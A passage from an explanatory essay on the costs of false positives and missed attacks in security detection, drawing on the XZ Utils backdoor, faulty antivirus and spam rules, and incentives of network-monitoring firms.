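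Antivirus programs initially missed the test files, but now detect them too and produce false positives. According to Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), they still flag the copies in the project's public history, although those files are harmless without the code that activated them.

### Who pays for each kind of error

Each of the three faulty rules affected many users on the same day. Users saw spam folders fill up, computers stop working and icons vanish, so the developers heard about it within hours. A missed attack usually harms fewer people, such as the owner of a stolen account, and they may not find out until much later. The XZ Utils backdoor was an exception in scale because it could have exposed a very large number of servers, but it also went unnoticed for a month.

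Some false positives go unnoticed too. If a filter moves a job offer to the spam folder, the recipient may never see it, and the sender may assume the recipient was not interested. But when an AI model refuses to answer a chemist's question, the chemist at least knows it refused.

False positives and missed attacks often harm different people, but the earlier calculation used a single weight for a false positive, as if they harmed the same person. Some of the analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed worked for companies that monitor other organisations' networks. They felt pressure to report anything suspicious, because a missed attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. The customer then had to deal with the extra alarms.

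Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alarm has a 2% chance of being real. Reporting it costs the monitoring company $1 and the customer $50 in staff time. A missed attack costs the customer $1,000 in damage, and the company has to pay the customer a $500 fine. The company will report the alarm, because reporting costs it $1 and staying silent would cost it an average of $10 in fines. But reporting costs the company and the customer $51 combined and prevents an average of only $20 in damage.

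PyPI's administrators wanted almost no false alarms. They have the opposite incentive because a missed package mainly harms whoever installs it. Both choices make sense for the people who make them, but a threshold that suits one party can be far from the best one overall.

### The failures that nobody writes up

These incidents became public because they were sudden and involved widely used software. A rule that loses one legitimate message a year for each of 10 million people may do more total harm than an update that disables 10,000 computers in one morning, but nobody will write an incident report about the rule. People also don't write reports about the many updates that cause no trouble, so it is impossible to work out from incident reports how often a new rule fails.

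The companies responsible for these errors also control most of the information about them. In its first statement, McAfee referred to "a number of customers", and the public heard the explanation for its failed test second-hand. Microsoft blamed an "incorrect detection pattern" without explaining how the pattern came to match shortcuts.

Misses are even harder to count, because undiscovered attacks go unreported. Freund found the XZ backdoor largely by chance, and that one discovery is not enough to estimate how many similar backdoors remain hidden.

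The research centre in Illinois has better records than most, with reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years, but only 54% of the reports give the attack's start time. Yang and colleagues found that the centre discovered 66% of attacks on the day they started, but that figure can cover only attacks whose timing the analysts could reconstruct. Attackers who hid well are probably more common among the attacks left out.
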